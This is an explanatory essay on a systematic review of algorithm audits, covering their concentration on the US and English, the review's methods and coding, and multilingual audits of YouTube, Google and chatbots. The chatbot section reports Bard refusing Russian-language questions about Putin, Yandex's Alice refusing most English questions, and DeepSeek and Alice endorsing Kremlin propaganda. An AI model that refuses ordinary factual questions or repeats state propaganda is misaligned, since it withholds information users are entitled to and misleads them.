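# The "WEIRD Audits?" review by Urman, Makhortykh and Hannák: language and country gaps in algorithm auditing

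## What the review asked and how it was made

*WEIRD Audits?* (2025) is a systematic literature review, which means that the researchers, Aleksandra Urman, Mykola Makhortykh and Anikó Hannák, found, screened and coded studies by a stated procedure that others can repeat. It covers 176 peer-reviewed studies in which academics tested the algorithms of online platforms, such as search engines and video sites, from the outside. The researchers recorded which platforms, countries and languages each study examined, and where its authors worked. They found that the studies concentrate on the United States, English and a few large platforms, and they argue for wider coverage. How far their findings can be trusted depends a good deal on what they counted as an audit and how they searched for studies.

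### Algorithm audits and their methods

An algorithm audit is an empirical study that tests an algorithmic system for problematic behaviour, usually by varying its inputs and recording its outputs. An early, simple example is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of advertising on Google, which Bandy (2021) describes in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, the first systematic review of such work. Sweeney ran 2,184 searches for people's names and recorded the ads, which required no access to Google's code. Ads that hinted at an arrest record tended to appear beside names associated with Black people, while names associated with white people tended to bring up neutral ads or none.

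Many audits also need a baseline. In 2015 Matthew Kay and colleagues searched Google Images for occupations such as "nurse" and "doctor" and compared the share of women in the pictures with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Women were consistently under-represented in the pictures. This result is specific to the US. The same test for Brazil or Japan would need that country's employment figures, and the searches might well return different pictures.

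Urman and colleagues distinguish six methods, and a study can use more than one. The most common is non-personalized scraping (87 studies), in which researchers collect results automatically without imitating any particular kind of user. Sweeney's name searches are an example. In personalized scraping (48 studies), researchers give automated accounts or browsers the traits or browsing history of chosen users and compare what each one receives. Auditors call these accounts sock puppets. Joshua Asplund and colleagues used them in 2020 to imitate white and African American users, and found that the accounts imitating white users saw more housing ads, while those imitating African American users saw more ads for predatory rent-to-own schemes. Crowdsourcing (32 studies) relies on real people, who run searches or pass on what a platform has shown them. Cédric Courtois and colleagues tested 27 social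 and political queries on Google with 350 Dutch-speaking participants and found no substantial differences due to personalization.

The other three methods are rarer. Ten studies, all on advertising, repurposed a platform's own functions. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, for example, bought Facebook ads for careers in science and technology, used gender-neutral targeting, and found that the ads reached fewer women than men. Three more studies were platform-led experiments, which Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn ran on their own systems. LinkedIn's staff tested a new ranking method for recruiters' searches that gave gender-representative results for 95% of queries, compared with 50% for the old one. Outside researchers could hardly have run that comparison. In a code audit, the third method, researchers read the program itself. The review contains only one, of open-source mobile news apps,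 and Urman, Makhortykh and Hannák attribute this to most large platforms keeping their code closed.

These categories differ slightly from those that Christian Sandvig and colleagues set out in 2014 and that Bandy adopted. The older scheme separated sock puppets from direct scraping. Researchers now often automate a browser even when they have no user in mind, because modern websites are hard to scrape otherwise. The use of an automated browser therefore reveals little about a study's design, so Urman and colleagues classify studies by whether the researchers modelled a specific user.

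### An earlier review and an untested guess

Bandy had reviewed 62 audits and sorted them by the main problem each one examined. Distortion, the largest group with 29 studies, occurs when an algorithm presents media in a way that obscures an underlying reality, for instance by favouring one political side or spreading false information. Discrimination (21 studies) occurs when an algorithm treats or affects people unequally by race, age, gender, location or similar traits. Misjudgement (7) is a wrong prediction or classification, as when an advertising system labels an unemployed person a corporate executive. Exploitation (5) is the improper use of other people's content or sensitive personal information.

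Bandy did not code the papers by country or language. In his limitations section, he acknowledged that English-speaking countries might account for most audits. He could not have settled the question from his material because he had limited the review to papers in English. He also disclosed that he speaks only English and has never lived outside the United States.

Before the review, researchers in other fields had measured how heavily their studies relied on people from Western countries, but nobody had done so for algorithm audits. In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan showed that behavioural research relied heavily on people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies, which they called WEIRD. They also showed that findings from these societies often fail to hold elsewhere. Computing researchers later made similar counts, two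 of which are cited in *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024), the preprint of the review by Urman and colleagues. At CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, 73% of studies drew on WEIRD samples. At FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, 63% of the papers examined from 2018 to 2022 used samples from the United States alone.

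### Why an audit's findings may not travel

A skew in coverage matters only if results from one place are a poor guide to another. People differ from one society to the next, and Urman and colleagues argue that an algorithm's results will too, even when a platform runs the same code everywhere, because the content available for it to select from differs between languages and countries.

Suppose a search engine ranks pages everywhere by the number of other sites that link to them, and a user looks up a false rumour about a vaccine. In a language where many newsrooms have debunked the rumour and linked to one another's articles, those articles rank first. In a language where hardly anyone except believers has written about it, pages that repeat the rumour rank first. An audit in the first language would pass the search engine and miss the problem in the second. The preprint itself gives a political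 example, in which a social media algorithm favours right-leaning over left-leaning posts in the United States. The same algorithm would not necessarily do so in a European multi-party democracy, let alone in an authoritarian state.

The argument gives a reason to expect differences but doesn't establish how large they are. More recent work supports it indirectly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnár, Škurla and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier findings about the app could be reproduced. They concluded that the results of one-off audits often hold only for a short time, and that how far they generalize depends heavily on the researchers' methods and on the state of the platform's algorithms and content. Their evidence concerns change over time, not differences between countries, but if a finding can stop holding when a platform's content shifts, it could plausibly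 also fail to hold in a different language.

### Three questions and two versions

The review addresses three questions. The first, adopted from Bandy, is what kinds of problematic behaviour the audits have diagnosed. The second is which countries, languages and group-based attributes, such as gender or race, the audits have focused on. The third is where the institutions behind the studies are based. Separating the second and third questions makes it possible to see whether researchers simply study the places where they work.

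The preprint came out on 20 January 2024 and covered 128 studies. In February 2025 the authors posted a revised version with 176 studies and its current title, and it appeared at the FAccT conference in Athens that June. It is on pages 375 to 390 of the proceedings, according to the bibliography site researchr. It received one of three honorable mentions. In FAccT's *Announcing Best Paper Awards*, the committee praised a "rigorous literature review" that highlights critical linguistic and geographical gaps. Both versions are still in circulation, so a figure quoted from "the review" may come from either.

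### Search and selection

The authors searched Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications. For the preprint, they ran an expanded version of Bandy's query on 25 October 2023. It found papers that used phrases such as "algorithm audit" or "algorithmic discrimination", or that cited any of four influential texts, including Bandy's review. The authors used a second set of terms, including "study", "experiment" and "agent-based", to find empirical work. The search returned 2,483 papers. Adding the papers that Bandy cited and removing duplicates brought the total to 2,532. The published version draws on a larger pool of 3,590.

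| Stage | Preprint | Published review |
|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts screened | 2,532 | 3,590 |
| Papers read in full | 200 | 280 |
| Excluded: system not public-facing | 35 | 50 |
| Excluded: theory or methods only | 14 | 20 |
| Excluded: about users, not the system | 5 | 12 |
| Excluded: about something other than the algorithm | 9 | 11 |
| Excluded: full text unavailable | 6 | 7 |
| Excluded: other reasons | 3 | 4 |
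| Studies kept | 128 | 176 |

The exclusions in the published version add up to the correct total of 104. The preprint reports 79 exclusions, but those it lists by reason add up to 72, the only total consistent with the 128 studies kept. The 79 looks like an error in the text and doesn't affect the published version.

Nearly half of the exclusions follow from the decision by Urman and colleagues to keep only public-facing systems, meaning those that ordinary people can use directly. Bandy's definition of a public system was broader and covered any system used in commerce or in a public setting such as policing, education or criminal justice. Urman and colleagues found this definition hard to apply because, during screening, they repeatedly came across systems whose public status was unclear. Their narrower rule excludes facial recognition for the police and the risk scores that courts use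 to predict reoffending, although Bandy had included four studies on criminal justice.

The narrower rule is easier to apply consistently, but it limits the results to how academics have covered online platforms. The review has no data on whether anyone has tested the algorithms that decide on welfare payments in India or on policing in Brazil. The full title of the second version makes this scope clearer by specifying "the algorithm audits of online platforms", whereas the first version was presented as a map of "the field of algorithm auditing".

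Urman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their search probably missed many studies of generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, because researchers who test these systems often do not describe their work as algorithm auditing. The review includes 13 audits of generative AI. It leaves out most research that compares chatbots across languages under the name of evaluation or benchmarking, and this gap will have grown since 2024.

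### Coding

For each remaining study, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannák recorded the platform, the type of problem, the method, the domain (search, recommendation, advertising and so on), the language of the content, the country context and the countries of the study authors' institutions. They also noted a more specific problem, such as filter bubbles or price discrimination, and, where relevant, the kind of harmful content and the social groups under study. They added each group attribute to their list when it first came up in a study, rather than fixing the list in advance, so that none would be left out.

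The review's argument rests mostly on two of these codes, language and country context. Language is the one that matters for the audit, such as the language of the search queries. It is coded as "Mixed" if a study used content in several languages without specifying them. Country context is the country on which the audit focused, again with "Mixed" for ambiguous cases. If researchers collected search results through an IP address in Germany, and the location could affect the results, the country is Germany. The language need not be the country's main one. For example, the appendix to the published review lists a 2024 study of personalization on Google with English as its language and Denmark as its country.

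### How well the method holds up

In the first round of screening, one author read the titles and abstracts alone. In the published version, this round removed 3,310 of 3,590 papers, or 92%. Bandy had screened papers the same way, and this is understandable for such a broad search, since most of the papers would have been plainly irrelevant. But there is no way to know how often a second reader would have kept a paper that the first one dropped. Such mistakes would seriously distort the findings on language and country only if they were more common for audits of some places than others, and nothing in the procedure suggests that they were.

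Two authors then coded all the studies. They agreed on the language in 80% of cases, on the country context and the problem categories in 90%, on the method in 96%, and on everything else in every case. Agreement was lowest on language, one of the two gaps the review is about. If the 80% figure applies to the full set, they disagreed about the language of about 35 studies. The review goes on to the lead author's synthesis without describing how the two settled their disagreements.

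Raw percentages also overstate the coders' reliability when one answer is very common, because two people who wrote down "English" most of the time without reading anything would still agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

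As a rough illustration, if the coders had only two labels, "English" and "other", and each used the first for three quarters of the studies, they would agree by chance in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. An observed agreement of 80% would then give a kappa of (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. The real scheme had many more labels, so chance agreement would be less likely and kappa somewhat higher. Bandy obtained a kappa of 0.42 in his first round, on 12 studies, and called it moderate. He revised his coding scheme, had a second coder try it on another 12 studies, and reached 1.0.

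The published review also repeats the preprint's agreement figures word for word, although it covers 48 more studies and the coding scheme had changed. For example, the list of specific problems gained a category for how platforms classify their users. The new studies may have produced the same percentages, but more likely the authors carried the sentence over. In that case, the figures describe only the first 128 studies, and we do not know how well the coders agreed on the rest. This does not mean the coding is wrong. The appendix lists every study with its main codes, so readers can check the language counts themselves, which is a better safeguard than an agreement percentage.

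### Searching in English

The most obvious objection is that the authors used an English search to look for a bias toward English. This search would be most likely to miss audits written in other languages, which are also the most likely to examine non-English content. Their use of Scopus adds to the problem. They cite a 2020 article by Jonathan Tennant whose title states that Scopus and Web of Science "are not global databases of knowledge".

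Urman and colleagues reply that they also searched in six other languages and found no empirical audits. This makes a large hidden literature less likely in those languages, but not in others, and at least one academic audit in Mandarin exists. Huang, Shi and Chen (2024), in *Reconstituting News Value in the Algorithmic Context*, used automated accounts to test a leading Chinese short-video platform. They found significant shifts between experimental settings in qualities of news videos such as timeliness, proximity and emotional intensity. The study appeared in a Fudan University journal within the period that the published review covers, but it is missing from the review's references. The review did include an audit of health videos on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which had appeared in an English-language journal.

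The Mandarin study does not seem to be an isolated case either. In *Hot Topics for Global Intelligent Communication Research 2023*, Shi and Chen (2024) surveyed a year of papers on AI and communication in leading international and Chinese journals, and named algorithm audits as one of five core research directions. Their survey pools the two groups of journals, so we can't tell from it how many of the audits were in Chinese, but Chinese scholars were clearly familiar with the method by then.

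The review also accepts only peer-reviewed studies, which leaves out most audits by civil society groups and journalists. Bandy acknowledged the same gap in his own review, which excluded ProPublica's well-known 2016 investigation of risk scores in American criminal justice. Journalists and civil society groups may do a larger share of the auditing in countries with few university researchers in this area. A count of academic papers would then make these countries look less examined than they are.

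Studies that the search missed would probably not change the broad imbalance toward English. The published review codes 132 of 175 studies as covering English. That share would fall to one half only if the search had missed 89 audits that did not involve English at all, which seems unlikely for peer-reviewed work. Missed studies could change the small counts much more. The review counts only five audits of content in Chinese, so five more in journals that Scopus does not cover would double that figure.

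## What the counts show about countries, languages, platforms and authors

Of the 176 studies in *WEIRD Audits?*, 100 examined the United States. Germany comes next with 24, then the UK with 10, France with 8 and Russia with 7. The studies are even more unevenly distributed by language. English appears in 132 of the 175 studies for which language mattered, German in 15, Russian in 9, French in 7, and Mandarin Chinese, Spanish and Italian in 5 each. No study focused on Hindi, which about 609 million people speak.

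### How to read the country counts

A country's count often overstates how closely it was studied, because it includes multi-country comparisons. Of the seven studies that included Russia, one was about Russia alone and the other six each compared at least four countries. All four studies that included India were also comparisons of at least four countries, so none audited a platform specifically for India. Another 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and the Philippines, appear only once.

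The small counts are also slightly unreliable. Urman and colleagues count four studies of India in one passage and three in another. Four looks right, because their appendix includes a 2024 audit of Amazon in India, the US, Germany and France that is missing from the lower count. The counts for France and Belarus also differ by one between passages.

A bigger uncertainty is that the authors coded 44 studies, a quarter of the total, as "Mixed" because the country was ambiguous. Without them, the US share rises from 57% to 76% (100 of 132). The true share could be anywhere from 57%, if none of the 44 covered the US, to 82%, if all of them did.

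The preprint, *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing*, has tables with the codes for each study. Of the 28 studies coded "Mixed", 18 looked only at content in English, so the label usually doesn't indicate international breadth. Eight of those 18 were audits of YouTube.

### How to read the language counts

One study can count for several languages, so the 132 studies counted for English may include some that also covered other languages. In the preprint's tables, 94 studies covered English, of which 81 covered only English and 13 covered at least one other language as well. One of those 13 compared search results about COVID-19 conspiracy theories in English, German, Estonian, Belarusian, Russian and Ukrainian. English-only studies made up 64% of the preprint's collection, while 74% of the collection included English.

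Urman and colleagues coded the language of 17 studies (18, according to their methods section) as "Mixed", meaning that the studies used several unspecified languages. Excluding them raises the English share in the published review from 75.4% to 83.5% (132 of 158), but the higher figure is not necessarily better, because it leaves out some work that went beyond English. Another 26 studies, 15% of all those reviewed, named their languages and did not include English.

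### The representation ratio

Whether English's 75% share of audits is too high depends on the baseline. Urman and colleagues compare their counts with two baselines, the world's speakers and online content, but do not calculate ratios. A representation ratio divides a language's share of audits by its share of a baseline, and a value above 1 means that the language is over-represented. For English, the ratio is 75.4 / 18 = 4.2 by speakers and 75.4 / 49 = 1.5 by content.

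The table extends the calculation to other languages. The speaker shares come from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, and the content shares from W3Techs, which surveys the languages used on websites. The published review gives the speaker share only for English, so the table takes the others from the preprint.

| Language | Share of audits | Share of speakers | Ratio by speakers | Share of online content | Ratio by content |
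|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.4% | 18% | 4.2 | 49% | 1.5 |
| German | 8.6% | 1.7% | 5.0 | 5.6% | 1.5 |
| Russian | 5.1% | 3.2% | 1.6 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| French | 4.0% | 3.9% | 1.0 | 4.4% | 0.9 |
| Spanish | 2.9% | 6.7% | 0.4 | 6% | 0.5 |
| Mandarin | 2.9% | 14.2% | 0.2 | at most 3.9% | at least 0.7 |
| Hindi | 0% | 7.6% | 0 | not given | 0 |

Urman and colleagues conclude that the field focuses too much on English and, "to a much lower degree", on German and Russian. The difference between English and German is large in percentage points, since English's share of studies exceeds its share of speakers by 57 points and German's by only 7. Relative to its size, however, German is over-represented about as much as English when size is measured by content, and somewhat more when it is measured by speakers.

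Mandarin gets a fifth of the attention that its number of speakers would suggest, yet it could be over-represented relative to its share of online content. The review gives no content share for Chinese, but it must be at most 3.9%, because Chinese is not among the six most common online languages that the review lists. If the share is below 2.9%, Mandarin is over-represented by this measure.

The content ratios are also slightly high, because some studies count more than once. This makes the audit shares add up to more than 100%, while the content shares add up to 100%. English makes up 65% of the review's 203 language counts, and using that share instead lowers the English ratio by content from 1.5 to 1.3.

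Online content is a reasonable baseline for asking whether auditors have sampled the web as it is. But it reproduces the web's existing imbalance. A language with few websites would need few audits by this standard, although a search engine may well do worst where it has little reliable material to choose from. W3Techs also measures websites, so its figures are a poor guide to the videos and posts on YouTube or TikTok.

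Speaker numbers are the better baseline for the review's motivating question, which is whose experience of these platforms nobody has checked. They are still rough, because many people are offline and many others search in a second language. An Indian user who searches in English, for example, gets some benefit from audits in English. The ideal baseline would be each platform's users by language, but the review has no such data.

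### Platforms

Of the 176 studies, 67 (38%) covered Google Search and 31 covered YouTube. Bing follows with 16, Twitter with 14 and Facebook with 13. TikTok has five and Instagram only two, which is very few for platforms of their size. Google's large share partly reflects auditors' preference for studying search, which 78 of the studies dealt with.

The only audited platforms from outside Western democracies were Yandex (9 studies), Baidu (4), Alibaba (1) and Douyin (1). We know even less about Russia and China than these counts suggest, because an audit of a platform doesn't necessarily examine what people in its home country see. The preprint included three audits of Baidu, China's leading search engine, but all three compared several search engines using English or German queries and examined the US or Germany, not China. The published review added a fourth audit, which used both Chinese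 and English queries.

### Where the authors work

Of the 176 studies, 96 (55%) had at least one author at a US institution. Germany follows with 32, Switzerland with 15, the Netherlands with 14 and Spain with 9. South Africa is the only African country represented, with one study, and no study had an author working in Russia.

Urman and colleagues found that the places where researchers work only partly match the places they study. Swiss institutions contributed to 15 studies, but no study in the review examined Switzerland. The reviewers' own work is part of this pattern. Of the 11 studies with a Swiss affiliation in the preprint, 9 had Urman or Makhortykh as an author, including the only one to focus on Russia alone.

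The preprint's tables make it possible to look at the match more closely:

- Of the 73 studies that covered the US, 58 had an author based there. The other 15 came entirely from elsewhere, including Sweden, India and Switzerland.
- Of the 70 studies with a US-based author, 58 covered the US and nine had "Mixed" countries. Only three named other countries and left the US out. They examined borders on online maps, YouTube in Indonesia and car insurance in Italy.

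Researchers in the US rarely focused their audits on another specific country, while a fair number of researchers elsewhere focused theirs on the US.

### Gender, race and other group attributes

The review also covers which groups of people auditors have compared. Of the 46 studies that looked at any group attribute, 38 included gender, and 32 of those treated it as binary. Some could hardly avoid this because employment statistics, a common benchmark, usually distinguish only men and women. Twelve studies looked at gender without any other attribute, so they could not have detected a problem specific to older women, for example.

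Race and age each appear in 17 studies. Eleven of the race studies covered only the United States, and five reduced race to two categories, white and either non-white or Black. Such categories may not suit other countries. Religion appears in only three studies and nationality in four. Caste, an important basis of discrimination in India, is not on the list, even though the authors added every attribute they came across.

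### Little change between the two versions

The 48 additional studies in the published review hardly changed the overall results. The US share was 57% in both versions, the English share rose from 74.0% to 75.4%, and the share of studies with a US-based author stayed at about 55%. If the coding of the earlier studies did not change, 38 of the additional studies (79%) covered English. The number of studies that named their languages and did not include English rose only from 20 to 26. However, the number covering Mandarin rose from one to five.

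Changes in the smaller country counts need more care to interpret, because the authors changed how they counted two very broad studies, one covering 191 countries and the other the whole European Union. The preprint included these studies in each country's total, and the published review left them out. Spain could therefore fall from eight studies to six even though the collection grew by more than a third. Russia took Spain's place in the top five with the same seven studies as before.

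### How audits compare with related research

Other researchers have made similar counts for computing conferences. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) recorded where the people in the data used in FAccT conference papers came from. They classed countries as Western using the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations, which puts all EU members in the West but not Japan, South Korea or Latin America. They also recalculated the earlier count for CHI and found that 76% of papers relied only on Western participants. The usual figure of 73% is a share of samples, and a paper can have several.

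Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) did the same for ICWSM, a conference on social media research, in *WEIRD ICWSM*. Urman and colleagues do not report how many audits were exclusively Western, but readers can use the preprint's tables to classify the 100 studies whose country is not listed as "Mixed" in the same way.

| Papers | Number | Only Western countries | Only non-Western | Both |
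|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm audits (preprint) | 100 | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| FAccT, 2018–2022 | 128 | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| CHI, 2016–2020 | 1,076 | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| ICWSM, 2018–2022 | 420 | 37% | 12% | 50% |

Audits and FAccT papers have almost the same geographic focus, including similar shares that covered only the US (57% of audits and 63% of FAccT papers). This is a little discouraging because many FAccT papers reuse old American datasets, such as US census data, while auditors of online platforms collect their own data and can often do so for another country remotely.

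ICWSM appears far more diverse, but much of the difference comes from an assumption. For 181 of the 420 papers, the users' country was unknown, and Septiandri and colleagues assumed that users were spread across countries in the same way as the platform's users in general. That would normally place a paper in the "both" column. If it did so for all 181, 157 of the remaining 239 papers (66%) were exclusively Western. Septiandri and colleagues note that the papers with known countries were more Western. They also compare the 27% of ICWSM papers that used only US data with 93.6% for FAccT, but the FAccT figure is a share of participants, not of papers.

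A ratio based on population gives a similar result. Septiandri and colleagues divide a country's share of all country mentions in a set of papers by its share of the world's population. For the US, this ratio is 10.9 at FAccT and 10.6 at ICWSM. The same formula gives about 9 when applied to the country counts in the published review. For India, the ratio is 0.20 at FAccT, 0.36 at ICWSM and about 0.09 in the review, so India is even more underrepresented in audits than at these two conferences.

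### Two figures that belong to another study

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a paper on the lack of audits in the Global South, wrongly credits Urman and colleagues with finding that 84% of platform audits used Western samples and that 65% of authors had Western affiliations. Both figures come from the 2023 study of FAccT papers. Urman and colleagues quote them as background when discussing earlier work.

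The 84% is close to the 85% in the table above, so this mistake does little harm. The 65% is more misleading. Septiandri and colleagues wrote that FAccT authors "represent 20 unique countries (65% Western)", which appears to mean that 13 of the 20 countries were Western, not 65% of the authors. Urman and colleagues reported it as a share of authors, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard then applied it to audits. It is much too low for audits. In the preprint, all but two of the 128 studies had at least one author at a Western institution. The exceptions were an Indian study of personalized news in the *New York Times* and a Brazilian study of stereotypes about physical attractiveness in image search.

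### Generative AI

The review includes only 13 studies of generative AI, so counts from research on the safety of language models are a useful supplement. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of these models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these datasets, 113 (78.5%) were only in English and another 16 combined English with other languages. Ten were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each.

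English is therefore part of 90% of these datasets, compared with 75% of the platform audits. English-only work makes up 78.5% of the datasets and 64% of the preprint's audits. Mandarin is better represented among the datasets than among the audits, although its ratio by speakers is still only about 0.5 if we count just the ten Chinese datasets. The broadest dataset covers 106 languages, but its creators translated the test cases automatically from English. Such a dataset can test whether a model handles the same request differently in another language, though it is less likely to contain the insults, rumours or political disputes that matter to that language's speakers.

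More recent work suggests that the imbalance has persisted. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), Yong and colleagues found in 2025 a significant gap in safety research on languages other than English, including some with plenty of digital text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of studies on languages with few digital resources, found that English was the most common language in every category of research, from benchmarks to adversarial attacks, even though the review excluded studies that dealt only with English.

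## What audits in other languages and countries have found

The counts show where auditors have looked. Finding out how platforms behave in the places they have skipped requires audits in other languages and countries. Some researchers have studied a single community, starting from a problem that people there had raised. Others have asked a platform the same questions in several languages and compared the answers.

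### Children's videos in Kyrgyzstan

In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) tested whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan away from Kyrgyz and towards Russian, which was compulsory in Soviet schools and is still an official language there. Members of the team had earlier spent about eight months with 15 families in the capital, Bishkek, where many children spoke only Russian, even when adults addressed them in Kyrgyz. Parents blamed YouTube, which prompted the audit. The researchers saw children watch 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian, but YouTube might have been pushing these videos or the children might have been choosing them.

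The researchers ran a sock-puppet audit, using automated browsers set to prefer Kyrgyz on machines in Kyrgyzstan. They collected 10,741 different videos. Students at a Bishkek university labelled the languages in each video by hand, because no publicly available model could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz.

YouTube's homepage was fairly balanced between Russian and Kyrgyz for users with no viewing history. In Bishkek, 232 automated browsers received recommendations in the two languages about equally often. Another 232 in Kochkor, a village 200 km away, received slightly more in Russian, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Recommendations did not differ significantly between the two places, even though native Russian speakers make up 23% of the population in Bishkek and only 0.06% in the region around Kochkor.

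Searches for children's topics showed a much clearer skew toward Russian. In May 2023 the researchers took 59 search terms popular with children and 85 popular with adults from Google Trends. The children's terms returned mostly videos in Russian, but 71% of those terms were themselves in Russian, so the researchers translated every term into both Russian and Kyrgyz and ran those searches too. Across all versions, the odds that a result was in Russian were still about 50% higher for children's topics than for adults' topics, and the odds that it was in Kyrgyz were about an eighth as high.

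The language of the results also depended on the search term. Searches for words that exist only in Kyrgyz returned more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language. Searches for names spelled the same in Kyrgyz and Russian, such as Minecraft and Harry Potter, returned mostly Russian videos.

In the last test, simulated children watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos and then browsed at random for eight steps. At first, YouTube recommended more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language. By the eighth step, English videos and wordless videos each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones in the recommendations. Recommendations stayed mostly in Kyrgyz for simulated adults who had watched Kyrgyz videos, and mostly in Russian for simulated children who had watched Russian videos.

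Escher and colleagues' browsing test suggests that children see more non-Kyrgyz than Kyrgyz content even after they have signalled a preference for Kyrgyz. Their abstract refers to "non-Kyrgyz content", which fits the results better than their conclusion that children see more Russian than Kyrgyz content, because the significant differences they report at the last step involve English and wordless videos. These children also received fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than brand-new users, but the comparison is rough because the new users saw only the homepage, while the children moved around the site.

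The team tried to repeat the audit in Haiti, Ukraine and Algeria. In Algeria they expected YouTube to favour French, the language of the former colonial power, but it mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. The researchers did not know enough about local concerns to interpret this result. The same difficulty affects the large multi-country comparisons that supply most of the review's coverage outside the West, because researchers can measure a difference in a country without knowing whether anyone there would consider it a problem.

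An earlier study of YouTube found a more direct harm. Nigatu and Raji reported in 2024 that speakers of Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government, often came across harmful or policy-violating content after innocent searches because YouTube's search system misinterpreted their queries. *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025) cites this finding as a reason to build better search tools for the language.

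### COVID-19 searches in four languages

A study of one community can't show whether speakers of other languages fare better, so researchers need to ask the same thing in each language. For *Is COVID-19 a hoax?* (2023), Dabran-Zivan, Baram-Tsabari and colleagues searched Google for three conspiracy theories: that 5G causes COVID-19, that the disease is a hoax, and that it is a biological weapon. They ran the searches in English, Russian, Arabic and Hebrew from ten countries in April and May 2022, and native or proficient speakers rated the first ten results of each search.

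| Language | Results | High scientific quality | No major scientific errors | Reject the conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 | 52% | 89% | 74% |
| Russian | 90 | 4% | 89% | 70% |
| Arabic | 90 | 23% | 99% | 56% |
| Hebrew | 30 | not given | 93% | 87% |

The gap in quality is very large, but the score depends heavily on whether a page names an author with relevant expertise and provides references or data. More than 40% of the English results came from scientific journals, compared with none in the other languages. The languages did not differ significantly in the share of pages without major errors or in the share that rejected the theory.

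The researchers also rated 39% of the Russian results as moderately or strongly conspiratorial overall, compared with 18% of the English ones. This was the only significant difference between any two languages on that measure. The Russian results were also less well sourced, but they were no more likely to contain major scientific errors.

The searcher's location made no significant difference to the results. A search in English from Nigeria brought up much the same pages as one from the United States, and the same was true across Russian-speaking and Arabic-speaking countries. If this holds for other topics, then for search engines the shortage of audits in other languages matters more than the shortage in other countries.

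However, Dabran-Zivan and colleagues counted a page again for each country in which it appeared, which makes the statistical evidence for differences between languages look stronger than it is. About 80% of the English results appeared in more than one country, so the 120 results contain at most 72 different pages. The results also date from 2022 and come from three queries on one subject.

### Chatbots on Russia and Ukraine

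In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) questions in English, Russian and Ukrainian about Vladimir Putin, his opponents, and American and Ukrainian politicians. The chatbots gave false information more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer factual errors, but still made more in Russian and Ukrainian. Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Putin.

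Chatbots are not always more accurate in English than in other languages. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT and Bing Chat could correctly label political statements as true, false or borderline. ChatGPT was right 79% of the time in English, 70% in Russian and 68% in Ukrainian. Bing Chat scored 66% in both English and Ukrainian and 70% in Russian, although it failed to answer 14% of the Russian prompts and 10% of the Ukrainian ones.

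These gaps can also change within a year. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) tested chatbots in 2023 and again in 2024 on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. In both rounds, Google's chatbot mentioned the Russian perspective, though without necessarily endorsing it, in 45% of its answers to Russian prompts, and Perplexity did so in 50%. In English, Copilot and Perplexity mentioned it more often in 2024 than in 2023, so a comparison between languages would have given different results in the two years.

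A more recent test suggests that the problem now depends heavily on the chatbot. Euronews (2026) reported that, according to the organization Policy Genome, the Chinese model DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers and gave misleading facts in another 14%. Its English and Ukrainian answers were mostly accurate, and Western models were generally reliable. The auditor, apparently describing the same study in the Kyiv Independent, wrote that the Russian company Yandex's assistant, Alice, endorsed propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English.

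The auditor asked six models about seven facts in each language, so each percentage is based on only seven answers. A score of 86% means six of the seven, 29% means two and 14% means one. Alice's result is still striking, but DeepSeek's could look quite different with another set of questions.

ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found much less variation between languages in the sources that chatbots cite. It asked chatbots in five languages about the war in Ukraine, and the language had little effect on how often they cited sources linked to the Russian state. The topic mattered more, as questions about peace talks led to twice as many of these citations as questions about Ukrainian refugees.

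ISD's result is compatible with the others, because a chatbot can cite the same sources in two languages and still make more mistakes in one of them. When ISD asked questions in Spanish and Italian, the Russian sources that the chatbots cited were mostly in English. A chatbot that draws on English sources whatever the language of the question depends less than a search engine does on what people have published in that language. This could narrow some of the gaps that Dabran-Zivan and colleagues found on Google.

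### News answers in 14 languages

The broadest comparison comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, but the rate varied widely between broadcasters.

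| Significant problem with | Overall | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sources | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |

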